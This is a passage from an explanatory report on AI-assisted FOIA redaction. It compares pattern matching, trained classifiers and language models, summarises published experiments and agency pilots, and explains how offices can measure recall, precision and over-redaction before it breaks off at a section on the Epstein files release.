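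The reviewer accepts, changes or rejects each box, and only then should the software make the redactions permanent. Until then, a box is usually just a shape on top of the page, and in a PDF the text underneath may still be there for anyone to select and copy. A proper export deletes that text and blanks the covered part of the image. It also removes comments, earlier versions, file properties and the hidden text left by character recognition. An officer can do a rough check by searching the finished file for a redacted name, such as "Ruiz", and by copying the blacked-out areas into an empty document.

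### Three ways to find a passage

The oldest method is to search for a fixed pattern. A rule such as "one letter followed by eight digits" finds passport numbers in that format, and anyone can read the rule to see why it matched. The rule also matches case numbers in the same format and misses foreign passport numbers in other formats. Programmers can extend the method with lists of names or keywords.

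*FOIA's Future* (Baron and Wilczek, 2026) reports that agencies have long been able to buy software that adequately finds Social Security, passport and telephone numbers by matching patterns. It also reports that 18.6% of agencies said in the National Archives' 2024 survey that they used some form of AI in FOIA processing. Most of what the agencies described was keyword search, removal of duplicates, redaction of numbers by pattern and, at some agencies, machine-readable output. An overseer told that an office "uses AI to redact" should therefore ask whether the software does more than match patterns.

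A trained model learns from passages that people have labeled, instead of following written rules. It learns which words and arrangements of words go with each label. One common type, a named-entity model, labels people, places and organizations, so it can find "Dana Ruiz" without a staff list. It does not determine whether the agency may withhold the name.

Other models learn directly from decisions about exemptions. The simplest ones count the words in a paragraph and give each word a weight for or against withholding. A more precise kind, called a tagger, labels each word as the start of an exempt passage, inside one or outside one, so it can mark part of a paragraph. RelativityOne's relevance tags apply to a whole document.

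Large language models can work without past decisions from the agency. Staff write instructions containing the exemption, the agency's guidance and the facts of the case, and the model applies them to each passage. The shortest prompt that Larooij and Graus tested asked whether a sentence would be deliberative under Exemption 5. A longer one defined the privilege and had the model work through whether a final decision was still open, whether the sentence gave an opinion or recommendation instead of a fact, and what followed from those answers. Other versions included five labeled examples.

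Which to choose depends mostly on the records:

| Method | Good choice when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | The information has a regular format and context rarely matters | Misses anything phrased or formatted differently |
| Trained model | The office has many consistent decisions on similar records | Copies the habits of the people who made the decisions, and may do worse on other people's files |
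| Language model | The records vary, past decisions are few or reviewers need a reason | Results depend heavily on the instructions, and reasons can mislead |

An office can also combine these methods, using patterns for numbers, a named-entity model for people and a language model for the remaining text. Security may limit which methods it can use. Larooij and Graus note that governments often cannot send unreviewed records to an outside company's servers, for legal or political reasons. Their paper therefore includes a model small enough to run on a single graphics card inside an agency.

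### The CBP email under each method

The table shows what each method would probably do with the email. These are predictions from how the methods work, not test results.

| Passage | Fixed patterns | Trained model | Language model | Facts missing from the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's name | Miss it without a staff list | Marks it | Marks it | Ruiz's role and the threats to inspectors |
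| Passport number | Mark it | Marks it | Marks it | Who made the request |
| Six-hour rule | Miss it | Marks it if staff withheld similar rules | Probably marks it | Whether CBP has disclosed the rule |
| Recommendation | Miss it unless a keyword matches | Probably marks it | Probably marks it | Whether CBP had decided, whether it later adopted the text, and what harm release would do |
| Length and result of the inspection | Leave it | Probably leaves it | Probably leaves it | None |
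| Sentence from CBP's website | Leave it | May mark it as a technique | May mark it as a technique | The text of the website |

Software that uses fixed patterns can decide whether to redact the passport number if the office has told it that the requester is not the traveler. It can also decide whether to redact the last sentence if it has a copy of CBP's website to check, since the officer needs an exact match there. A much more sophisticated model might withhold that sentence just because it sounds like law enforcement.

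Whether the trained model marks the six-hour rule for redaction depends on what staff withheld from earlier files. If they always withheld the signs that inspectors look for, the model will probably mark this one, and it will keep doing so after CBP publishes the rule unless someone updates the system.

The officer can give a language model the missing facts as instructions, including that the requester is a reporter and what the inquiry revealed about the threats, the six-hour rule and the supervisor's open decision. A capable model might then propose the same four redactions as a careful officer. The officer still has to answer the difficult questions first, but one inquiry may serve for hundreds of emails about the same airport. The instructions would need dates, because "no decision has been made" stops being true when the supervisor decides.

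The accuracy of a proposed redaction also depends on how much text the software labels at a time. The email is a single paragraph, so software that labels whole paragraphs would have to withhold or release all of it, and either would be wrong. Software that labels sentences would come closer, but it would still hide "I recommend" and the opening words about CBP's system, which the agency can release. To withhold only the exempt words, the software needs to label phrases, or the officer needs to shorten its redaction boxes by hand.

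### Spreadsheets, audio and video

In a spreadsheet, the meaning of a cell depends on its column heading and the rest of its row. A nine-digit number might be a Social Security number or a shipment number. Once staff know what a column contains, they can treat the whole column alike, so spreadsheets may be easier to redact than email. But a spreadsheet can also reveal information that isn't visible on the screen, through hidden columns, formulas that refer to deleted cells, and summary tables that keep a copy of the original data. Staff should delete the contents of the cells they redact rather than color them black, and then export the visible values to a new file.

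For audio, software usually makes a transcript with a time for each word, finds the passages to redact and masks the matching sound. If it transcribes a name incorrectly, it may leave the name audible. A speaker's voice can also identify them after their name is removed. In video, faces, badges, license plates and computer screens may also need redaction. None of the text experiments below measures how well audio or video tools work.

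### Experiments on deliberative material

The published tests on US records deal mainly with the deliberative process privilege, which is one part of Exemption 5. When Baron and colleagues began, they knew of no earlier research that used machine learning to separate out material under any FOIA exemption. They needed documents full of internal advice that researchers could read and share, and found them at the Clinton presidential library. The collection has 509 documents from the files of two White House policy lawyers, Cynthia Rice and Elena Kagan.

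Baron labeled each paragraph as inside or outside the privilege. A second FOIA lawyer independently labeled 447 of the paragraphs, and the two disagreed on 75, or about one in six. Many of the disputed paragraphs were in talking points for officials, on which court rulings conflict. When the lawyers met to settle their differences, they put 62 of the 75 inside the privilege.

The researchers then compared several kinds of software, training each on four-fifths of the paragraphs and testing it on the remaining fifth, then repeating this with a different fifth held out each time. On Kagan's files, one of the word-counting models, a support vector machine, found 72% of the exempt paragraphs, and 67% of the paragraphs it marked were exempt. On the batch that both lawyers had labeled and discussed, these figures rose to 87% and 80%.

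A keyword search for a dozen words, including "proposal," "suggest" and "candid," found only 32% of the exempt paragraphs in Kagan's files. On a score that counts both missed exempt paragraphs and wrongly marked ones, it did worse than marking every paragraph. The list contains "recommendation" but not "recommend," so unless the software also matched related word forms, it would miss the recommendation in the CBP email.

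These results slightly overstate how well the software performs. Paragraphs from the same document could appear in both the training and the test material, and the researchers found that differences between reviewers, file owners and topics made the task harder. They also left out the foreseeable harm standard and treated every document as a draft. The software therefore had to recognize text that looks like internal advice, which is only part of deciding whether an agency may withhold it.

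Baron and other colleagues later tried ChatGPT 3.5, an older version. According to Larooij and Graus, it was no better than the earlier software at finding deliberative passages. It was more useful for explaining why to withhold them. In *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future*, Baron reports that its reasons were at least as good as those in typical agency letters and sometimes better. He and his colleagues found no invented court cases in its citations. Typical letters are a low standard, since many contain only boilerplate, and Baron concedes that ChatGPT's explanations fell well short of what lawyers write in appeals. He wants staff to review both the decisions and the explanations.

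Larooij and Graus, at the University of Amsterdam, ran the most informative of these experiments. They used 4,502 sentences from the Clinton documents, which Karl Branting and colleagues had relabeled one sentence at a time. Only the 1,291 sentences (29%) that were "always deliberative," whatever their context, counted as positive. Larooij and Graus tested eight kinds of prompt on two language models: Qwen3.5 9B, which an agency can run on its own equipment, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast commercial model. Nothing links this Gemini model to the Google tools that CBP is acquiring.

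The table compares some of their results with the scores of Branting's trained models. Recall is the share of deliberative sentences that the software marked, and precision is the share of marked sentences that were deliberative.

| Software and method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, trained on labeled sentences | 59% | 68% |
| BERT (an earlier language model), trained on labeled sentences | 71% | 73% |
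| Qwen, short question | 46% | 71% |
| Qwen, reasoning steps and five difficult examples | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen, vote among up to three runs | 40% | 77% |
| Gemini, short question | 81% | 55% |
| Gemini, reasoning steps and five difficult examples | 76% | 56% |
| Gemini, vote among up to three runs | 79% | 56% |

The small model's recall was twice as high with a prompt that included reasoning steps and difficult examples as with the vote. Gemini did best with the short question, and adding examples made its results worse. An agency therefore can't assume that a prompt it has tested on one model will work on the next, even if the change is a routine upgrade.

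To reach 80% recall, at 54% precision, Qwen would mark about 1,900 sentences, of which roughly 870 were not in the "always deliberative" group. It would still miss about 260 that were. The labels ignored context, so some of the 870 might be exempt when read as part of the whole document. A reviewer who accepted every proposed redaction would still withhold a great deal of releasable text.

On the collection's hardest batch, the same prompt raised recall to 75% for Qwen and 83% for Gemini, compared with 57% for BERT. This result supports language models more strongly than the overall figures do, because BERT had an advantage in the main comparison, where its training and test sentences could come from the same person's files. Qwen and Gemini's results also don't establish a limit on what language models can do, since both models are modest by the standards of late 2026, and Larooij and Graus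 expected that other models might produce different results.

The researchers also looked at sentences that all eight prompts had classified correctly. Of the deliberative ones, 85% contained a first-person word such as "I" or "we," compared with 35% of the others, and 75% contained a verb such as "could" or "should," compared with 17%. This explains why a model would probably mark "I recommend that we stop using this rule." It also suggests that a model could wrongly mark the same sentence if an official wrote it about a decision the agency had already made, since the wording would be identical.

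### Exemptions with and without published tests

For the other exemptions, published evidence is thin or indirect:

- Exemption 5: US tests exist for the deliberative process privilege. For attorney-client privilege and work product, Baron and colleagues cite research on civil lawsuits, which could be extended to FOIA.
- Exemptions 6 and 7(C): researchers have tested software that finds names and other personal details, for example in medical records. UK researchers have also tested a similar exemption for personal information. Neither measures the American balance between privacy and the public interest.
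- Exemption 1: the nearest test is again British and covers harm to international relations, which overlaps with classified foreign-policy information but uses a different legal test.
- Exemptions 2, 3, 4, 8 and 9, and the rest of Exemption 7: the research reviews by Baron's and Larooij's teams list no tests. Work may exist elsewhere, but a vendor that claims accuracy here should have to produce its own evidence.

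The UK work used 3,801 government documents, of which 502 contained sensitive information of one or both kinds. Other researchers can't obtain the documents because they are still sensitive. This problem probably also explains much of the gap in the American research. Old White House advice is public, so it can go into a shared test set, but a useful test of Exemption 7(E) or 4 would need real screening methods or business secrets. An agency has those in its files and could run the test internally.

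Some tools go beyond the published research. MITRE's FOIA Assistant suggests redactions under at least three exemptions, including the deliberative process privilege, according to the University of Maryland College of Information. Baron helped test it by labeling hundreds of Clinton White House documents, and told NBC News that it was "not perfect" but could be a great help. His labels concern the privilege, so they can't be used to judge how well the tool handles the other exemptions.

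### Whether training on past redactions repeats past mistakes

Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thinks automated redaction will make over-redaction worse. She argues that agencies already tend to withhold too much and that "AI trained on existing responses will reflect that." She told FedScoop that automating redactions "almost guarantees" that DHS will over-redact.

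The mechanism she describes is real. A trained model treats its examples as correct, so if staff withheld every sentence containing an opinion, the model would learn to do the same. In Baron's experiment, two lawyers labeled the same 447 paragraphs. Baron put 166 inside the privilege and the second lawyer 229, or 38% more, although both were experts with no agency to protect. Models trained on their separate labels would start out recommending quite different redactions. A system that keeps learning could make matters worse, because if hurried reviewers accept a doubtful redaction, it may become another example for the model to follow.

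The Amsterdam results suggest that giving a language model the law instead of the agency's old decisions is not enough to prevent over-redaction. Neither Qwen nor Gemini was trained on past redactions for the experiment, yet at their highest recall both marked more than a quarter of the sentences outside the "always deliberative" group. BERT, which had learned from labeled examples, marked about a tenth. The comparison is not quite fair, because BERT also missed more deliberative sentences and had learned from researchers' labels, not an agency's redactions. Still, the results show that software can over-redact without having learned to do so from an agency.

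One cause of unnecessary redactions is the goal that designers choose. Larooij and Graus prioritized finding exempt text over avoiding unnecessary redactions, reasoning that missing a sensitive passage can do more damage than proposing too many redactions. Baron's team weighted the two kinds of error equally when tuning its software, although it noted that FOIA reviewers prioritize finding exempt text. That priority is reasonable if a reviewer removes the unnecessary redactions. Otherwise, it leads to withholding text in doubtful cases, which is roughly the opposite of what FOIA requires.

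An agency's past decisions can also influence a language model through its instructions, which might include old redactions as examples or internal guidance that interprets an exemption too broadly. The model could itself be trained on agency records. HHS has said that its contractor Anata trained its models on HHS records. Kunkler's objection would apply in full if those records included past redactions. If they were unredacted, the models may have learned mainly the department's vocabulary.

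Kunkler is right about the danger, but "almost guarantees" is too strong for a DHS system whose training data are unknown. An overseer should ask what examples the system learned from, who labeled them, what examples its prompts include, and how the agency weighed missed passages against unnecessary redactions. An agency that wants to train on its own decisions could favor those that changed on appeal or in court, since they show where staff withheld too much. Baron and colleagues first looked for documents that agencies had withheld under Exemption 5 and later released, but could not find enough. Agencies are better placed to assemble such a collection because they hold both versions.

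### Baron's proposal for coordinated AI agents

All the systems above pass a document to a person after proposing redactions. Baron and Eliot Wilczek, a data management engineer at MITRE, imagine software that would handle a request from beginning to end. Every requester would get a "FOIA AI Liaison," which would direct other AI agents.

Suppose someone asks for all records on a surprise US intervention abroad. The liaison would work out which offices probably hold them and discuss the dates, people and topics with the requester. Once they agreed on the scope, it would estimate a timetable, search the agency's systems and suggest ways to narrow the request if it found too many records. Other software would then look for exempt passages.

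The requester would next receive a sample of the records with reasons for the redactions, instead of waiting for the complete release. If the requester objected that a reason was inadequate, the liaison would revise its approach and produce another sample. This exchange is the proposal's biggest departure from current practice. At the end, the liaison would send the records and a letter explaining how the search worked, which AI processes it used, why it withheld passages and how to appeal. The requester could keep asking questions during the appeal.

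Samples would be useful even if people did all the redacting. A mistaken rule, such as treating every email from a lawyer as privileged, would show up after 20 documents instead of 20,000. The FOIA Advisory Committee, a group of experts that advises the National Archives, has already recommended a version of this.

Baron and Wilczek present the plan as speculation about the coming decades, and in March 2026 they knew of no agency that had built AI agents into its FOIA process. The agent that HHS lists for its Health Resources and Services Administration, still in pre-deployment, would be an early attempt. Marshall cites a separate 2026 paper by Baron for the idea that AI could interpret requests, find and redact records, and answer the requester. That paper is on the website of a workshop on AI and open government, held in Singapore on June 8. *AIOG 2026 program online*, by Graus, lists Baron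 among its organizers.

Baron and Wilczek answer the objection that nobody can see inside such a system by arguing that requesters can't see much of the present process either. They wait for months and receive thin explanations. This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI with an ideal FOIA office, but it is less helpful to a requester who wants to know why a particular sentence is missing. An officer can at least explain under oath what they considered, while a model's written reason may have little to do with how it reached its answer.

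Coordinating several agents also brings technical risks. In one of the Amsterdam tests, a second agent criticized the first one's answer and a third settled disagreements. Larooij and Graus examined 1,538 cases in which the third agent sided with the critic. Their figures imply that 740 of those decisions corrected a mistake and 798 introduced one. The critic was especially likely to clear sentences that were in fact deliberative. Gemini handled several agents better than Qwen did, so stronger models may avoid the problem, but an agency would have to test the agents together as well as separately.

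Baron and Wilczek identify judging foreseeable harm as one of the hardest steps to automate. The liaison would need to know about current events, the agency's plans and what the public has already learned, and then predict the effects of releasing a particular passage. They suggest that this may be "a bridge too far" for today's AI, though perhaps not for long. The liaison might get many of those facts from the agency's files and the news. For the CBP email, it would still have to find out, probably by asking them, whether inspectors at that airport would stop reporting bad rules if their criticism became public.

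## How to measure whether the proposals are right

To test a redaction tool, an office needs passages for which it already knows the right answers. Suppose it has 1,000, and experienced staff have decided that the agency may withhold 100 of them and must release the other 900. The tool marks 180 passages for redaction, including 95 of the 100 that the agency may withhold.

| | Exempt | Releasable | Total |
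|---|---|---|---|
| Tool marks | 95 | 85 | 180 |
| Tool leaves alone | 5 | 815 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The tool's recall, the share of exempt passages that it marks, is 95 of 100, or 95%. Its precision, the share of marked passages that are exempt, is 95 of 180, or 53%. It misses 5 exempt passages and marks 85 releasable ones, so its error rate, the share of all passages that it gets wrong, is 90 of 1,000, or 9%.

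A vendor could truthfully advertise that this tool finds 95% of exempt material. But if staff accepted every proposal, the agency would withhold 85 passages that it had to release, almost as many as it withheld properly, and the requester would lose more than 9% of the passages they were entitled to. *Text Sanitization Beyond Specific Domains* (2023), a paper on redaction with language models, points out that low precision is a sign of over-redaction.

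The answer key has to apply the whole legal test, including foreseeable harm. Otherwise a tool can get a perfect score and still propose redactions that the law forbids.

### Why a low error rate proves little

Most text in most records is releasable, so a program can have a low error rate even if it misses the exempt passages. If only 20 of 1,000 passages were exempt, a program that redacted nothing would have an error rate of 2% and a recall of zero.

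The same thing happens with real software, to a lesser degree. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal et al., 2025) tested language models on invented texts containing personal details. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, had an error rate of 3% but missed 14% of the details. One version of Mixtral, an open model, had an error rate of 2.7% but missed almost 17%. An office that chose between them by error rate would pick the one that missed more personal details.

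A tool's score also depends on whether the office counts passages, words or pages. The invented CBP email about Officer Ruiz contains four passages that the agency may withhold, totaling 25 words. If a tool marks the officer's name, the six-hour rule and the recommendation but misses the passport number, its recall is 75% by passage and 96% by word, since the number counts as one word. If the office counts pages, the tool has failed on the email's only page.

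Researchers do not agree on which unit to use when scoring proposed redactions. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) measure how much of each item the software covers, in characters, and average across items so that an internet address in four parts doesn't count four times as much as a password.

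A FOIA office should measure missed redactions by counting passages, because a short passage such as a passport number can do as much damage as a long one. It should measure over-redaction by counting words as well as passages, because a box over a whole paragraph hides more from the requester than a box over a name.

### What HHS has reported about its pilot

HHS's figures for the pilot at its headquarters are much more detailed on how much the software processed than on how accurate it was.

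In one test the software processed 13,089 pages from 1,102 documents in 8 hours and 4 minutes, roughly 1,600 pages an hour, and applied 148,813 redactions, about 11 a page. In another test, with much shorter documents, it processed 44,811 pages from 13,456 documents in 19 hours and 16 minutes, roughly 2,300 pages an hour.

Review speed varies far more for spreadsheets. The software reviewed 17,457 cells in 2 minutes and 29 seconds, or 117 a second. It took "a few days" to review another 231,457 cells, some of which held narratives of more than 1,100 words. If "a few" means three, that is less than one cell a second. The speed on one set of records therefore does not reliably predict the speed on another.

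All of these times exclude the analysts' review of the software's first pass, and they don't measure whether the redactions were right. Eleven redactions a page might be too few for a list of patients and far too many for a policy memo, and HHS doesn't describe the records. The most useful figure to add would be how many of the 148,813 redactions analysts removed, which would give a first idea of how much the tool over-redacts.

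HHS says that records "submitted for HHS review" have so far had an error rate below 5%, which it calls the highest accuracy standard. It doesn't say what the rate is a percentage of, so the table shows how many mistakes a 5% rate would allow in the 13,089-page test under four interpretations.

| What the error rate counts | Mistakes allowed |
|---|---|
| Documents | 55 |
| Pages | 654 |
| Proposed redactions | 7,440 |
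| Words, assuming 300 a page | About 196,000 |

If HHS counted proposed redactions, the tool's precision is above 95%. That would be excellent, but the figure would leave out any exempt text the tool missed. If HHS counted words, a program that redacted nothing could also meet the standard on records with little exempt text. The claim is strongest if HHS counted documents and treated any document with a mistake as an error. That seems unlikely for documents averaging 12 pages and 135 redactions each.

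It is also unclear whose errors HHS counted. "Submitted for HHS review" suggests that HHS received the records after the software, and possibly other people, had handled them. According to HHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2026) for Anata's redaction suite, which is probably the pilot's software, "legal review personnel" edit the proposed redactions and prepare records for HHS to review. If they corrected the records before HHS measured the errors, the 5% describes the software and its first reviewers together, and the software alone could be considerably worse.

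HHS also reports that, in the pages its staff checked by hand, "not a single name, personal address, or identifying number was left unredacted." This claim is about recall, and only for personal details, which software finds most easily. It doesn't cover internal advice or business secrets, although the tool also proposes redactions for commercial information.

Taken literally, the claim means that the tool left no name visible and therefore over-redacted. Agencies have to release many names, such as those of senior officials, as HHS itself did in the case about COVID-19 injury claims. HHS probably means that the tool redacted every name it should have, but then HHS should also report how many names the tool redacted unnecessarily.

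### How much a clean sample proves

HHS doesn't say how many pages people checked or how it chose them. Suppose they checked 300 randomly chosen pages and found no misses. If 1% of all the pages contained a miss, the chance that all 300 were clean would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the sample would rule out a miss rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not a lower rate. In a batch of 13,089 pages, a 1% rate would mean about 130 pages with an exposed name or number.

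A shortcut for this calculation is to divide three by the number of pages checked. It works well except for very small samples.

| Pages checked, no misses found | Highest plausible share of pages with a miss | Pages in the 13,089-page batch |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,240 |
| 100 | 3% | 390 |
| 300 | 1% | 130 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 40 |

These limits apply only if the pages were selected at random and the people checking them noticed every miss. If staff looked at the first 300 pages, or at one request with unusually tidy records, the result can't be extended to the rest. A page without personal details can't contain a miss, so if only 30 of the 300 pages had such details, the office has tested the tool on only 30 pages. The tool could still be missing personal details on almost a tenth of the pages that contain them.

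HHS is well placed to publish better figures. According to its privacy assessment, it will use personal information in the records to evaluate the "accuracy, efficiency, and reliability" of the Anata software. The system logs the AI's recommendations and what reviewers do with them, and HHS keeps the logs with the exact redacted text for 18 months. HHS could use those logs to calculate how often reviewers reject a proposal under each exemption. It couldn't use them to get a trustworthy recall figure, because they don't record passages that both the software and the reviewer missed.

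### The State Department's results

The State Department has published more detail about a related system, which sorts old diplomatic cables into those it can declassify and ones that must stay secret. Officials gave the press high figures for the first trial, on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. Government Executive (2023) reported "around 96% agreement with human reviewers", while FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* put it at 97% to 99%. But reviewers declassify the vast majority of such cables. State declassified 98% of the next year's batch, from 1998, so a program that approved every cable would have agreed with those decisions 98% of the time.

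State's slides on the National Academies website are much more informative because they report declassifications and exemptions separately. The model gave each 1998 cable a score between 0 and 1. It declassified cables below 0.10, exempted those above 0.90 and left the rest to people. At first, about 61% of the cables scored below 0.10 or above 0.90. Reviewers then checked a random sample of 2.5% of the model's decisions, State retrained the model, and that share rose to about 92%. In a second check, the reviewers agreed with the model on 99.5% of the 2,037 declassified cables they checked, but on only 58.1% of the 405 exempted ones.

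The second figure is the model's precision on exemptions, which is little better than that of the imaginary tool at the start of this section. An overall score would have hidden this low precision. The model declassified 91% of all cables and exempted 1%, so the average of the two agreement rates, weighted by those shares, is still about 99%.

The slides also allow a rough estimate of recall. Reviewers disputed about 10 of the 2,037 declassified cables. At that rate, the model would have wrongly released nearly 0.5% of all cables, while it correctly exempted about 0.6%. So among the cables it was confident about, it caught only a little over half of those that needed protection. This estimate could easily be off by 15 percentage points or more, since it depends on ten cables and a rounded 1%, but it shows how a model can have 99.5% agreement with reviewers on releases and still have mediocre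 recall.

State blames the 58.1% on reviewers who misread the declassification guidance, and says that reinforcing the policy with them solved the problem. That may well be true, but State doesn't give a corrected percentage. If the reviewers misread the guidance on exempted cables, they may have misread it on declassified ones too, so State should have rechecked both groups.

None of these results measure FOIA redaction. The State Department's model labeled whole cables under the rules for classified information, and people reviewed every exemption before it became final. FOIA officers can still use the method of reporting releases and exemptions separately.

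More agencies may soon have results. The National Archives reports in its *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* that it is comparing a custom model on Amazon's cloud with a Google service for finding and redacting personal details in digitized archives. It will choose between them based on test results. Its 2024 survey of agencies had seven questions about FOIA, according to OGIS (2025), the federal FOIA ombudsman's office. In a future survey, the National Archives could also ask agencies whether they have measured their tools' recall and precision, and where they published the results.

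### How to design a test

An office can run a good test with its own staff and records. It should first write down the software version, the instructions given to the model and the unit it will count in, so that nobody can later choose the unit that makes the results look best.

Reviewers should draw the sample at random from all the text the tool processed, including pages where it proposed nothing, because those pages may contain exempt passages it missed. The sample also has to contain enough exempt passages. If the tool found 95 of 100, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If it found 19 of 20, measured recall is again 95%, but the range widens to between 76% and 99%. If 2% of passages are exempt, reviewers must read about 5,000 to find 100. An office can save work by sampling more heavily from the records most likely to contain exempt text, as long as it weights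 the results back to the true proportions. Passages from the same file tend to resemble each other, so the sample should include a few passages from each of many files.

Two experienced reviewers should then decide each passage independently, without seeing the tool's proposals. They need the same facts an officer would have, such as who made the request and whether the agency had reached a decision. One reviewer isn't enough, because people disagree about the hard cases. When Brynjólfsson and colleagues had 85 people redact documents, the participants matched the answer key on 89.4% of the items that anyone should hide and 94.1% of the safe text, but only 47.7% of the items that depended on context. They were judging privacy in general, so FOIA officers applying a specific exemption might agree more often. However, Baron's two FOIA lawyers also disagreed about one paragraph in six.

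The reviewers should discuss their disagreements, and a third person should decide any that remain. The office should publish the original disagreement rate alongside the results. If the reviewers disagreed on 15% of the Exemption 5 passages, a three-percentage-point difference between two tools on that exemption is little evidence that one is better. Some passages will remain open to either answer, and the office can report those separately.

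Brynjólfsson and colleagues instead use a score that doesn't penalize software for leaving a context-dependent item alone, or for redacting it if the redaction starts and ends in the right place. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, the best class of AI models averaged 0.81 on this score, against 0.77 for the people. That is a strong result for finding clear-cut personal details. But context-dependent items make up most of the work in FOIA redaction, and a score that accepts either choice can't show whether a tool handles them well.

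### Results for each exemption

An office should calculate recall and precision for each exemption, because a single figure mostly reflects the most common one. Suppose that of the 100 exempt passages in the first example, 80 are personal details and 20 are internal advice. The same overall result could then break down like this:

| | Exempt passages | Tool marks | Correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
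| Exemption 6 | 80 | 84 | 80 | 100% | 95% |
| Exemption 5 | 20 | 96 | 15 | 75% | 16% |
| Total | 100 | 180 | 95 | 95% | 53% |

With these results, the office could use the tool for personal details and turn it off for internal advice. If the office looked only at the bottom row, it might reject a tool that would be very useful for one exemption, or accept one that is nearly useless for the other.

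The test should also check whether the tool gives the right exemption for each redaction. In the tests by Garza and colleagues, the Mixtral version found 83.4% of the personal details, but it both found and correctly labeled (for example, as a name or an email address) only 55.3%. A wrong label still hides the text, so it might not matter to someone interested only in privacy, but it would lead a FOIA requester to argue against the wrong exemption. If the tool writes reasons, reviewers should judge those too, especially whether each names a specific harm.

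Results from one set of files may not hold for another. Larooij and Graus note that for the earlier models trained on the Clinton documents, the best recall was 78% on the easiest batch and 60% on the hardest, although both batches came from Elena Kagan's files. An agency with several FOIA offices should test the tool in each one.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

Researchers often combine recall and precision into one score. The F1 score weights them equally. The F2 score, which Larooij and Graus prefer, weights recall twice as heavily as precision. The tool in the first example gets 0.68 on F1 and 0.82 on F2.

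An office does better to weight each kind of mistake by how bad it is and add up the total. That tool misses 5 exempt passages and wrongly marks 85, while a more cautious one misses 15 and wrongly marks 20. If a miss is five times as bad as an unnecessary redaction, the first tool gets 110 penalty points and the second gets 95, so the second is better. If a miss is ten times as bad, the totals are 135 and 170, so the first is better. The tools tie when a miss is 6.5 times as bad. The second tool has the higher F2 score, 0.84 to 0.82, so an office that considers a miss ten times as bad would choose the wrong tool if it relied on F2.

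The ratio should differ between exemptions. Exposing an informant's name can get someone killed, and the agency can't take it back. Releasing a mildly embarrassing draft does far less damage, so accepting many unnecessary redactions to avoid a few misses makes little sense for Exemption 5. The harm from an unnecessary redaction also depends on whether the reviewer removes it. The office should therefore measure errors twice, in the tool's proposals and in the release that staff approve.

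### When to repeat the test

Each new model, prompt or threshold needs a new test, since a prompt that works on one model may fail on another. A model trained on old records also becomes less accurate as records gradually change, a problem called "data drift". The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), written after the department's AI had reviewed 450,000 cables, recommends planning for retraining and continued human checks to deal with this drift. The department kept people checking partly to notice new topics.

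An office should keep one sample fixed, so that it can compare versions of the tool, and draw a fresh one for each test. The fixed sample alone isn't enough, because a vendor that has seen it can adjust the tool to do well on those pages.

### Marshall's test: more information, sooner

A tool can have good recall and precision without helping requesters, for instance if checking its proposals takes as long as redacting by hand. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Adam Marshall proposes testing each use of AI against FOIA's purpose, which he describes as disclosing as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible. In his example, an agency that introduced a search tool would check whether requesters got faster responses afterward.

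The fairest test of the redaction tool would randomly assign similar requests to ordinary processing or to processing with the tool. The office would record how long each request took from filing to release. Independent reviewers would then read a sample from both groups, without knowing which group each request came from, and measure how much of the releasable text the requesters had received.

Speed and completeness can conflict. Suppose requesters in the AI group received 90% of the releasable text after 30 days, and the others received 95% after 60. A reporter on a deadline might prefer the first result. Someone who needs a particular memo for a lawsuit might prefer the second, because the memo could be in the additional 5%. The office should report both figures instead of combining them into one score.

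Marshall's measure also needs a limit on under-redaction, since an agency could score well on it by releasing everything unread. The reviewers should count the exposed names and other exempt passages in both groups, and the office should stop the trial if the AI group exposes clearly more.

A random comparison within one office can still mislead. If the tool saves officers time and they spend it on requests handled without the tool, both groups get faster and the tool seems to make no difference. If requests handled with the tool take up the most experienced reviewers, the other requests slow down and the tool looks better than it is. An agency with several FOIA offices can reduce this problem by introducing the tool first in a few offices chosen at random and comparing whole offices. HHS could do this if its pilot succeeds and it extends the tool, one center at a time, to the other five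 request centers in its planned merger.

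## How staff check the proposals

In every plan that agencies have described, employees review the software's recommendations. Tests by Brynjólfsson and colleagues showed that people redact imperfectly even without AI, as did the disagreements between Baron's two lawyers.

Those tests covered only a few documents. The best-documented case of a large release made under pressure is the Justice Department's publication of its files on Jeffrey Epstein.

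### How the Justice Department redacted the Epstein files

The release of files under the Epstein Files Transparency Act, which the president signed on November 19, 2025, shows how a large human review can go wrong. It doesn't show how well anyone applied FOIA, because the Act has its own list of permitted redactions.

The Department of Justice's *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), a letter to Congress, describes a largely manual process. More than 500 lawyers and other employees did the first review of more than six million pages, or roughly 12,000 pages each. At a minute a page, that would take each person 200 hours, or five working weeks. Many had less time. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ’s Epstein Files Staffing Surge Beset by ‘Very Rocky Start’* reports that the department told a judge on January 5, 2026, that it would divert 400 attorneys to the work. The department published most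 of the files on January 30.

Another 40 attorneys checked samples of the first reviewers' work and told them about common mistakes, including over-redactions. Federal prosecutors in New York and Florida made extra checks. The New York office reread some especially sensitive categories of documents, every document in which a search found a known victim's name, and a random sample of the rest.

Under the Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), the review platform highlighted names from a confidential list of victims, and the first reviewers drew the redactions themselves. The protocol warned that the highlighting could miss misspelled names, could mark people who were not victims, and did not work on spreadsheets or images.

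A sworn declaration later identified the platform as Everlaw, which also offers generative AI tools. Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether reviewers used those tools. Until there is evidence that they did, the release counts as a case of people checking documents with the help of highlighted names, not as a failure of AI redaction.

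### What the reviewers exposed and what they hid

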